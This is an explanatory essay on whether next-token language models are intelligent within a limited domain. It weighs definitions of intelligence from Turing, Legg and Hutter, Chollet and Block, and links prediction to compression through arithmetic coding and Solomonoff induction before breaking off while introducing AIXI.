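# Prediction as intelligence: are next-token language models intelligent within a restricted domain?

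## How a next-token predictor works and what is being asked of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, developers have the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly so that the predictions improve. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion pieces of text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). After this stage, developers train the network to answer questions, write software or act on a user's behalf.

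People who agree on all of this still disagree about how to interpret it. One view is that predicting text well is real intelligence within a limited domain. Some critics reply that it is imitation without intelligence, and others that the domain is not limited.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Claude Shannon used next-word prediction to produce imitation English in 1948, long before modern language models. Shannon opened a book at random, read until he found the last word he had written down, copied the word that followed it, and repeated the process with another book. The result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the whole is nonsense because the procedure looks back only one word. Looking back further by counting longer sequences soon fails. Williamson notes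 that when he wrote his lecture, Google found no page containing the three words "tickled an echidna". A usable predictor therefore needs sensible probabilities for sequences that nobody has written before, which counting cannot provide.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or word fragments. Williamson splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with "tickled" becoming "tick" and "led" and "echidna" taking three. Common English words are usually single tokens because so much training text is English. Words in other languages tend to be split into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. Because this list is finite, the network can give every token on it a probability.

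Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the output with the words "So long and thanks for". Their imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (These add up to 1 only because the illustration leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. A real model spreads at least a sliver of probability over all of it.)

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the program draws "all" after "So long and thanks for", the network next receives "So long and thanks for all" and assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the" and 0.17 to "your". The program then draws again. Repeating these steps is called autoregressive generation, and chatbots produce long answers this way.

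The program's rule for choosing a token is separate from the network. The program can always take the most likely token, or it can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before drawing one at random. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) insists on distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample, because the cautious, even tone of a typical assistant depends partly on these settings, and a bad reply is only one sample from the distribution.

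The same loop answers questions. If the input is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", then "Charles" is a likely next token, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Once "Charles" is added to the input, "Darwin" becomes likely.

During training, the network receives the true text up to each position, even where it would have predicted something else. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this arrangement by its usual name, teacher forcing. During generation, the network instead works from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

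### The log loss

Training needs a score for each prediction. The standard one is the log loss:

loss = −log₂ p(next token | tokens so far)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1, the loss is 0. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Take a sentence of four tokens, "The cat sat down", and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

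| Tokens so far | Next token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 1/8 | 3 |
| The | cat | 1/32 | 5 |
| The cat | sat | 1/4 | 2 |
| The cat sat | down | 1/4 | 2 |

The losses add up to 12 bits over four tokens, and their average, 3 bits per token, is the cross-entropy. Raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity, here 8, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the model had given "down" a probability of only 1/1024, the loss on that token would have been 10 bits and the average would have risen to 5. Because giving a very low probability to the token that comes next produces a large loss, a model keeps its average loss low by giving each possible token a probability that matches how often it actually follows.

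When training starts, the weights are random and, as Williamson notes, the network spreads its probability almost evenly. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, an even spread gives a loss of 16 bits per token. Training lowers the loss, but not to zero, because text is not fully predictable. The lowest average loss any model could reach is the entropy of the text, which also links prediction to data compression.

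What a model must learn to lower the loss varies greatly from one token to the next. Jurafsky and Martin give several sentences with the last word missing. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and completing "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" takes a fact about literature. In their example, "The professor said that" is followed by "he", and a model that sees many such sentences may come to associate professors with men. Williamson adds a harder case from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, where the missing token is the name of a point in the middle of a proof. A mathematician can see from the paragraph that some point belongs there, but to tell which one with near certainty, the reader has to know some geometry and have read the previous page. In all these cases, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave the correct token.

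Companies track their models' average loss closely but seldom publish it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the average loss of 13 of the company's models on its own program code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. (If these figures use natural logarithms, as many researchers do, 0.99 is about 1.43 bits per token.) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) leaves out OpenAI's internal model and fits two straight segments to the rest, with the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and about 0.156 per year after it. Nobody knows how far the latest figure is above the lowest possible loss. The numbers also depend on the choice of test text, so they can't be compared directly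 with another company's.

### Three meanings of "it only predicts the next token"

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, list "LLMs can only predict next-tokens" among the popular slogans people use to dismiss these systems. The slogan can refer to the training objective, the computation the trained network performs, or the form of its output, and it can be true of one and false of another.

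The training objective is the log loss, which scores a network only on the probability it assigns to the correct token. Two networks with quite different inner workings can therefore get the same score.

The computation consists of the steps that turn the input text into probabilities for the next token. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of processing blocks. Each block updates the lists using the tokens so far, and the last stage converts the result into probabilities. Designers specify the blocks, but what the blocks compute depends on weights learned in training, and researchers have to find it out by experiment.

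Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how Claude predicts where a line break will fall. According to Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the network represents quantities such as the number of characters already on the line as positions along a helix in six-dimensional space, and it compares quantities by rotating the helices. The next-token objective does not specify this method. Alexander compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain through survival and reproduction, though a person working out a sum is not thinking about either. Knowing the objective does not settle whether a given computation counts as understanding.

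Producing text one token at a time does not restrict which probabilities can be assigned to whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In the worked example, that is 1/8 × 1/32 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 4,096. Any assignment of probabilities to complete documents can be broken down this way, so *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats generating a document token by token as statistically equivalent to generating it whole. A particular trained network may still get the probabilities wrong. The tokens also don't have to be prose. Lin points out that the software around a model can treat its output as a database query or a command to another program, and each call to the model is still next-token prediction in this sense.

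### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Williamson describes it roughly as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to produce insults, lies or gibberish as the part of the internet it learned from. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may continue with five more questions if the text resembles the start of a quiz.

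Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the network further on chosen pairs of instructions and good responses, and also use people's ratings of its answers or reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. All of these methods change the same weights that the first stage set. Lin describes post-training as writing new regularities into the network, and warns against picturing it as a detachable filter on an untouched core. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but predicting text was only part of its training objective. Its probabilities no longer estimate only how people's writing continues, because post-training has shifted them towards responses that earn approval or reward.

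The leading systems of 2026 are all post-trained, so their abilities do not by themselves show what prediction alone produces. These systems include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude moved ahead of Gemini on one independent scorecard in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

How much it does show depends on what post-training contributes, and the heads of science at two leading companies describe that contribution differently. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pachocki writes of techniques that "elicit the latent capabilities" of the base model, which suggests that the model had already acquired them by learning to predict. But he also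 grants that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it far more capable without changing its loss.

### The restricted-domain view and its rivals

The restricted-domain view is that a next-token predictor is intelligent, but only within a limited domain. A domain here is the range of inputs, outputs and tasks over which one judges a system's competence. The view combines three claims, and evidence could count against any one of them separately:

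1. Good prediction takes intelligence. Past some level of accuracy, no cheap substitute for intelligence will lower the loss any further.
2. Trained models have that intelligence. They predict well enough to need it, and they do so by the right sort of computation.
3. The intelligence stops at the edge of a domain. There is a boundary that one can describe in advance, and competence falls away beyond it.

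An Effective Altruism Forum post on measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks comes close to this position. Its author holds that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that few people would call clever, was already superhuman at next-token prediction. The author suspects that what people call generality is competence at the sort of tasks mammals face, so a system could be far ahead in its own domain and look stupid on other tasks.

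The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues represent the view that trained language models have no intelligence, however low their loss. In 2021 they called these models "stochastic parrots", which Gomes and Shyam take to mean that the models mimic language without understanding it. Lin adds that the claim about meaning was one part of a wider critique, which also covered the scale of the models, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text.

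Pachocki takes the opposite view, describing modern AI as mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. He proposes the loss as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". He reports that transformative abilities appeared in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics as the loss on OpenAI's code fell below 0.8. He expects more as the loss falls further, though he does not know what they will be. His account implies that the domain does not have the limit described in the third claim.

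## What "intelligence" means, and how a pure predictor fares under each definition

Pachocki, Bender and defenders of the restricted-domain view disagree partly about what "intelligent" means. Researchers have defined intelligence by how a system behaves in conversation, how well it achieves goals, how efficiently it learns, or what goes on inside it. A base model is hard to classify under any of these definitions, so it helps to compare it with three easier cases: a pocket calculator, a chess engine, and a person with expert skill in a single field.

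### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and type their answers, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version usually called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

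The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying he never could write poetry. The interrogator also sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100, an error a person might make.

Turing offered the imitation game as a sufficient test of thinking, but he granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

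The weak point of a conversational test is the interrogator, who may be easily fooled. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If the user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers a stricter definition without a judge, under which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

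A base model can't take the Turing test unaided, since it may answer a question with more questions. It needs a prompt that looks like the transcript of an interview with a person, and a program that stops it before it writes the interrogator's next line. With these, its training suits it to the test rather well. Legg and Hutter explain why in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they discuss Mahoney's proposal to test machines on text prediction. A machine fails the Turing test when it produces a sentence that would be improbable from a human, so a system that predicted human dialogue extremely well could pass.

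"Extremely well" is a demanding condition here because log loss is an average over many tokens, while an interrogator is looking for the one reply in an hour that no person would give. The model must also continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them.

Some people think that a system which puts out one word at a time couldn't be intelligent however well it did. The blog post *Can LLMs really be intelligent?* replies with a thought experiment: put a person in a closed box and let them pass out one word at a time. The person is still intelligent, so the output format can't rule intelligence out. (It is no evidence of intelligence either.)

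### Achieving goals across environments

Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In their simplest example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and before each toss the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would eventually notice and switch.

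The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is its performance added up over every environment in a very large set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
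- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on that environment. It halves with each extra bit of program.

Simple environments dominate the sum. For example, an expected reward of 0.9 in an environment with a 10-bit description adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to an agent's score. A perfect result in an environment with a 20-bit description adds less than 0.000001.

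Some weighting is necessary because E is infinite, and an infinite set has no equal-weight average. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Legg and Hutter also admit that K is not computable, so nobody can work out the exact score of anything.

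The formula still allows some comparisons. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a high reward in the chess environment. But chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the formula, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation, takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. That learner would play chess very badly, but it earns some reward in a huge number of simple environments.

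A base model fits the formula for Υ badly because prediction comes with no reward of its own. After training, the network receives no score and does not act to obtain one. To calculate Υ, a tester has to supply the missing parts, and there are at least two ways to do so.

One way to apply the measure to a predictor is to treat prediction itself as the environment, with tokens as observations, predictions as actions, and a reward that grows as the loss falls. The model would do very well in this environment, but the environment would be enormously complex, since any program that produced human writing would be very long. Its weight in the measure would therefore be close to zero, and the model would score about as low as Deep Blue.

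The other is to write out a record of the game as text and take the model's next token as its move. The most probable move can then differ from the one that earns the most reward. Suppose the two coins almost always land heads, and the record shows a player who has guessed 1 forty times and lost nearly every time. A good predictor will give 1 as the most probable next guess, even though 2 is the guess that earns the money. If the record instead showed a player who learned from losses, the same model might well produce the better guess. Only a model combined with a particular prompt therefore has a score.

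Legg and Hutter concede that a system without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they think this intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They also object to tests in which the subject only predicts sequences, because success in the world requires being more than "an insightful spectator". Their view of observability seems too harsh, since a base model's predictions are easy to observe and can be useful, but their objection fairly describes what pure prediction leaves out.

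### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's performance on a task reveals little about its intelligence, because a developer can raise performance by writing the solution in by hand, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores the right action for each situation and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough data, this program would "solve" any video game, but its ability to generalize would be tiny and would never grow.

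He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over some scope of tasks, taking three things into account:

- **Priors** are whatever the system starts with, such as hand-written rules or, in people, the abilities that evolution built in.
- **Experience** is the data and practice that the system has had.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the new situations differ from the ones the system has already met.

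*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses intelligence as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. If two people learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, and neither had a head start, the one who needed ten rounds is more intelligent in this sense than the one who needed a thousand.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A retired mathematician who learns slowly but can still prove hard theorems would be a problem case for that reduction.

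How intelligent a base model is under this definition depends on which system one is judging. If it is the whole training process, the system gained a great deal of skill but needed a vast amount of experience to do so. Counting three words to every four tokens, a person who read 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need about 170,000 years to get through the training text of Llama 3.1 405B. The gap in efficiency is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the training produced many skills at once, so each took less experience than the total, and because a child starts with priors from evolution that a network with random weights lacks.

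If the system is the finished model, its weights no longer change, so it acquires no lasting skill. It can still learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a few sentences in an invented code with their translations, a model may translate the next one correctly. Because this takes so little experience, it could count as very efficient learning on Chollet's ratio. The skill disappears with the prompt, but the definition sets no minimum for how long a skill must last, so a defender of language models can reasonably count these cases as evidence of intelligence.

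Chollet wants intelligence tested on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before, and it is hard to know which tasks qualify for a model trained on much of the internet. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to supply them. In 2019 he judged that deep learning systems resembled a lookup program. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet made this judgement before today's language models existed, and he allowed that later methods might generalize better, but he insisted that high skill alone would never prove that they did.

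### Block's lookup table

The definitions so far describe a system from outside. Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

Block's argument uses an imagined machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and records them on tape. They might settle on the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and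 types the second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.

Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it replies sensibly to anything. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

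The table would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences and assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then has 10^1500 possible versions. Even three sentences from each side give 10^90, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The programmers could store one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, instead of every possible conversation, but three exchanges would still need about 10^45 replies.

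The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits, at 16 bits each. By Block's figures, a table covering just one remark and one reply would have 10^15 entries, more than 150 for every bit in the model. The training text couldn't have supplied such a table either, because its 15 trillion tokens make fewer than a trillion 20-word sentences.

A model that gives sensible replies across that whole range must therefore compute them from something far more compact than a list. It has to use regularities, so that what it learned from some sentences carries over to others. So language models don't work the way Block's machine does, and this is the best point the thought experiment offers their defenders.

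It doesn't follow that language models are intelligent. People have tested them on only a tiny fraction of possible remarks, so the claim that a model can handle all of them is an extrapolation. A model can also memorize some passages and compute the rest. And Block points out that a machine built only to do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person might need only a fairly small table and some tricks like Weizenbaum's.

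A process compact enough to avoid a lookup table might still be the wrong kind for intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the behavioural definition by requiring a system to produce sensible replies without the explosive growth that makes a lookup table infeasible. A language model meets this condition, since it uses the same weights however long the conversation runs. But Block replies that adding the condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. He also describes a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body. It needs no table, but Block thinks it arguably isn't doing philosophy.

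*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the whole approach, contending that the machine's lack of intelligence comes from its linguistic behaviour and not from its internal processes. Legg and Hutter would call an agent intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, even if it relied on a gigantic table to do so. They give much the same answer to John Searle's Chinese room, a related argument about understanding. Their position is consistent, but it suits engineers better than people who want to know whether a model thinks. Block's position offers a way to disqualify a system but no way to confirm that one is intelligent. He says that intelligence takes a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he can't say more exactly what this is.

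### Where the verdicts differ

| | Turing test | Goals across environments | Efficiency in learning | Internal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Fails | Near the bottom | None | Almost certainly too simple |
| Chess engine with fixed rules | Fails | Very low | None | Probably too narrow, but unclear |
| Expert in one field | Passes | Unknown, but well above the chess engine | Depends on how fast they learn | Qualifies |
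| Base model | Might pass with the right prompt | No score without a prompt and a goal | Poor in training, possibly good within a prompt | Depends on what researchers find inside |

A calculator does badly under every definition, as it should, even though it is far better than people at arithmetic. Expertise also makes little difference under any of them. A heart surgeon passes the Turing test for the same reasons as any other adult. Under Chollet's definition, the surgeon's intelligence depends on how quickly they learned surgery and could learn something else, so the skill gained from thirty years of practice doesn't count as greater intelligence.

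People often compare a language model to a specialist. A specialist has a narrow skill on top of a general ability to learn, and we call the specialist intelligent largely because of that general ability. A chess engine has only the narrow skill. A base model can learn from its prompt, which puts it somewhere between the two, and how close it comes to the specialist is an empirical question.

### Whether intelligence can be limited to a domain

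The restricted-domain view needs a definition that allows something to be intelligent within one domain and incompetent outside it. The Turing test doesn't provide one, at least for domains defined by subject matter, because the interrogator may raise any topic. Legg and Hutter complain that when the Loebner competition restricted the topics, the successful programs concentrated even more on faking human fallibility. The Turing test does restrict the medium to typed text. Turing thought this an advantage because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so he would not have considered confinement to text a serious limit on intelligence.

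Universal intelligence rules out intelligence within a restricted domain even more firmly. A system that excels in only one environment gets a low score, and the measure doesn't count it as intelligent within that environment. If E, the set of environments, contained only chess, Deep Blue would score as highly intelligent, which is the result Legg and Hutter designed the measure to avoid.

Chollet defines intelligence as always relative to a scope of tasks, and he thinks this is true of people as well. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by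 human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that human intelligence is specialized and that calling it "general" is a mistake.

If human intelligence is limited in scope, a limited scope can't rule out intelligence in a language model. But the domain has to be wide enough to contain tasks that are new to the system, or there would be nothing for it to learn efficiently. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* complicates this. If intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, greater intelligence should bring a broader range of skills, so if a system improved while its domain stayed the same, we would need to explain why.

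Block's condition doesn't specify how broad a system's domain must be, so the right kind of processing could in principle operate on a narrow range of inputs. He allows that a system, like Robinson Crusoe, could be intelligent and know nothing of the last twenty-five years.

The restricted-domain view is therefore best stated in Chollet's terms or Block's, and neither accepts a low loss as sufficient evidence of intelligence. Chess is the standard cautionary example. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use in chess, including planning, weighing ends and means, and several kinds of learning. As Chollet tells it, researchers assumed that a machine would need those abilities to win. Deep Blue won without them by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and what its builders learned applied to little besides similar board games. The claim that good prediction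 takes intelligence rests on a similar assumption about text. The assumption is safer for text than for chess, because no small set of fixed rules generates what people write, and a table of replies, the most obvious shortcut, is already too big after one exchange.

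## Prediction and compression

The claim that good prediction takes intelligence is related to an older claim that good compression does. To shorten a file without losing anything, a program has to find regularities in it, and finding regularities is a large part of what intelligent people do. The link between compression and intelligence is a conjecture, but if it holds, there is some reason to call a language model with a low loss intelligent, because mathematics links prediction to compression. That mathematical link is solid in one direction, but a proof from October 2026 shows that it is conditional in the other.

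### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to turn predictions into a short file. The sender and the receiver run the same predictor. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in alphabetical order, giving each symbol a share equal to its predicted probability. The sender then keeps the share of the actual first symbol, divides it according to the next prediction, and repeats this to the end of the text. Any number in the final share identifies the text.

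Suppose the alphabet has only the letters A, N and T, and the text is TAN:

| Text so far | Predicted probabilities | Next symbol | Share kept | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A 0.5, N 0.3, T 0.2 | T | 0.8 to 1 | 2.32 |
| T | A 0.6, N 0.3, T 0.1 | A | 0.8 to 0.92 | 0.74 |
| TA | A 0.1, N 0.5, T 0.4 | N | 0.812 to 0.872 | 1.00 |

The final share is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 wide, which is the probability the predictor assigned to the whole text. The log losses add up to −log₂ 0.06 ≈ 4.06 bits.

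The sender now takes the midpoint of the share, 0.842, and writes it as a binary fraction. To decide how many digits to keep, the sender rounds 4.06 up to 5 and adds 1. The six digits are 110101, which stand for about 0.828. The receiver sees that 0.828 lies in T's share of the whole, then in A's share of that, then in N's, and so recovers TAN. (The receiver also needs to know that the text has three letters, or the alphabet needs an end marker.)

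The code is therefore 6 bits long, while the log loss is 4.06 bits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses this version of the method, whose code never exceeds the log loss by more than 2 bits. The method saves nothing on a text this short, because there are only 27 possible three-letter texts and five bits are enough to number them. But the extra bits are added once per text rather than once per symbol, so the code length and the total log loss are nearly equal for a long text.

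Bad predictions make the file longer. If the predictor had given T a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the final share would have been 20 times narrower and the log loss 4.3 bits higher. Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can be shorter on average than the entropy of the text. A predictor with the lowest possible loss therefore gives a compressor within 2 bits of the best possible one.

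### From compressors back to predictors

Mazor and colleagues prove that the conversion also works in reverse if the compressor preserves order, meaning that when one text comes before another alphabetically, its code also comes first. Arithmetic coding preserves order because it assigns the shares alphabetically.

Feeding random bits to a decompressor gives each text a probability of coming out. Ten random bits match a given 10-bit code once in 1,024 tries on average, so a text with a 10-bit code comes out at least that often. Short codes correspond to high probabilities, and the log loss on any text is at most the length of its code in bits.

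To predict the next token, the program also needs the total probability of all texts that begin with the tokens so far, and of those that continue with each candidate. There may be too many of these texts to list. But texts with the same beginning are adjacent in dictionary order, and an order-preserving compressor gives them neighbouring codes. The program therefore only has to find the first and last codes of each block, which it can do quickly by binary search. Predictors and order-preserving compressors are therefore equivalent to within 2 bits per text.

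For other compressors, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but not feasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, and most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

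The counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Each file in the example consists of a 2,000-bit output followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced it. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator again to recover the output. The compressed file is then 1,000 bits long, and no code could do better on average.

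A next-token predictor reads the output first and can do little better than guess it, so it loses about 2,000 bits before it reaches the seed. Mazor and colleagues show that the gap grows in proportion to the length of the file. If the seed came first, an efficient predictor could calculate everything after it and the gap would disappear. Unlimited computing power would also remove the gap, because the predictor could try every possible seed.

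Every good predictor yields a good compressor, and this is the direction that matters most for language models. The title of *Language Modeling Is Compression*, a 2024 paper by Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has become a slogan, but it is too strong if it also means that every good compressor yields a good left-to-right predictor. A compressor can read a whole file before writing anything, so it can exploit regularities that a left-to-right predictor finds too late. For example, if a file of pseudorandom numbers ends with the seed that generated them, a compressor can store the seed and the generating program instead of the numbers, while a predictor reaches the seed only after it has had to predict the numbers. Few books have this structure, and it is hard to say how often the difference matters in ordinary writing.

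Delétang and colleagues also tried to build predictors out of ordinary compressors. They appended each candidate token to the text and measured how many bits it added to the compressed file. The resulting predictors were poor. One reason, according to Mazor and colleagues, is that this method can introduce an error at every token. Take a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. File lengths come in whole bits, so they can express odds of 1 to 1 or 2 to 1, but not 3 to 2. Even the better of these loses 0.014 bits per toss, or 14,000 bits over a million tosses. (A simpler reason is that ordinary compressors find few of the regularities in text.)

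### Shannon's guessing game and Solomonoff's formula

The idea that compressing text draws on knowledge goes back at least to an experiment Shannon published in 1951. He had a person guess each letter of an unfamiliar passage in turn until the guess was right, and recorded the number of guesses, which was one for most letters. A receiver could recover the passage from the list of these numbers with the help of someone who would make exactly the same guesses in the same order. Because the list consists mostly of ones, it compresses well.

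Shannon used such counts to estimate the entropy of written English, which Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives as about 1 bit per character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits. The estimate is lower because the guesser knows spelling, grammar and something about the subject. Mahoney's argument linking text prediction to the Turing test also applies to compression, but it concerns an ideal and includes no rule for how much intelligence a partial success represents.

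Ray Solomonoff worked out what ideal prediction would be for any kind of data. His method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In the form that Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out, the weight of a string x is:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

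Here |p| is the number of bits of the program p that the computer must read to produce x. M(x) is the probability that a computer fed random bits prints output beginning with x. The predicted probability that the next symbol is y is M(xy) / M(x), the share of M(x) that comes from programs that print y next.

For example, suppose the data are 01010101. A program that repeats 01 forever might take 10 bits, and one that prints these eight digits and then only 1s might take 20. The first would have 1,024 times the weight of the second, so if we consider only these two programs, the next digit is much more likely to be 0 than 1. Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments in the same way.

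For any process that a computer could simulate, Solomonoff's M(x) is at least some fixed fraction c of the true probability of x. The total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor therefore exceeds that of a predictor that used the true probabilities from the start by at most log₂(1/c) bits, however long the data run. If c is 2^(−1,000), the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, or at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. Roughly speaking, the simpler the process, the smaller the extra loss.

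Nobody can compute this predictor exactly, because some programs run forever without printing the next symbol and no general method can identify them all. A computer can only approach M(x) from below. The guarantee does not apply to language models, although people sometimes describe them as practical approximations of Solomonoff's method.

### What AIXI adds to prediction

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions. The programs now take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI considers the programs that fit its history so far, gives shorter ones more weight, and calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan up to some horizon, allowing for what it would learn on the way. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

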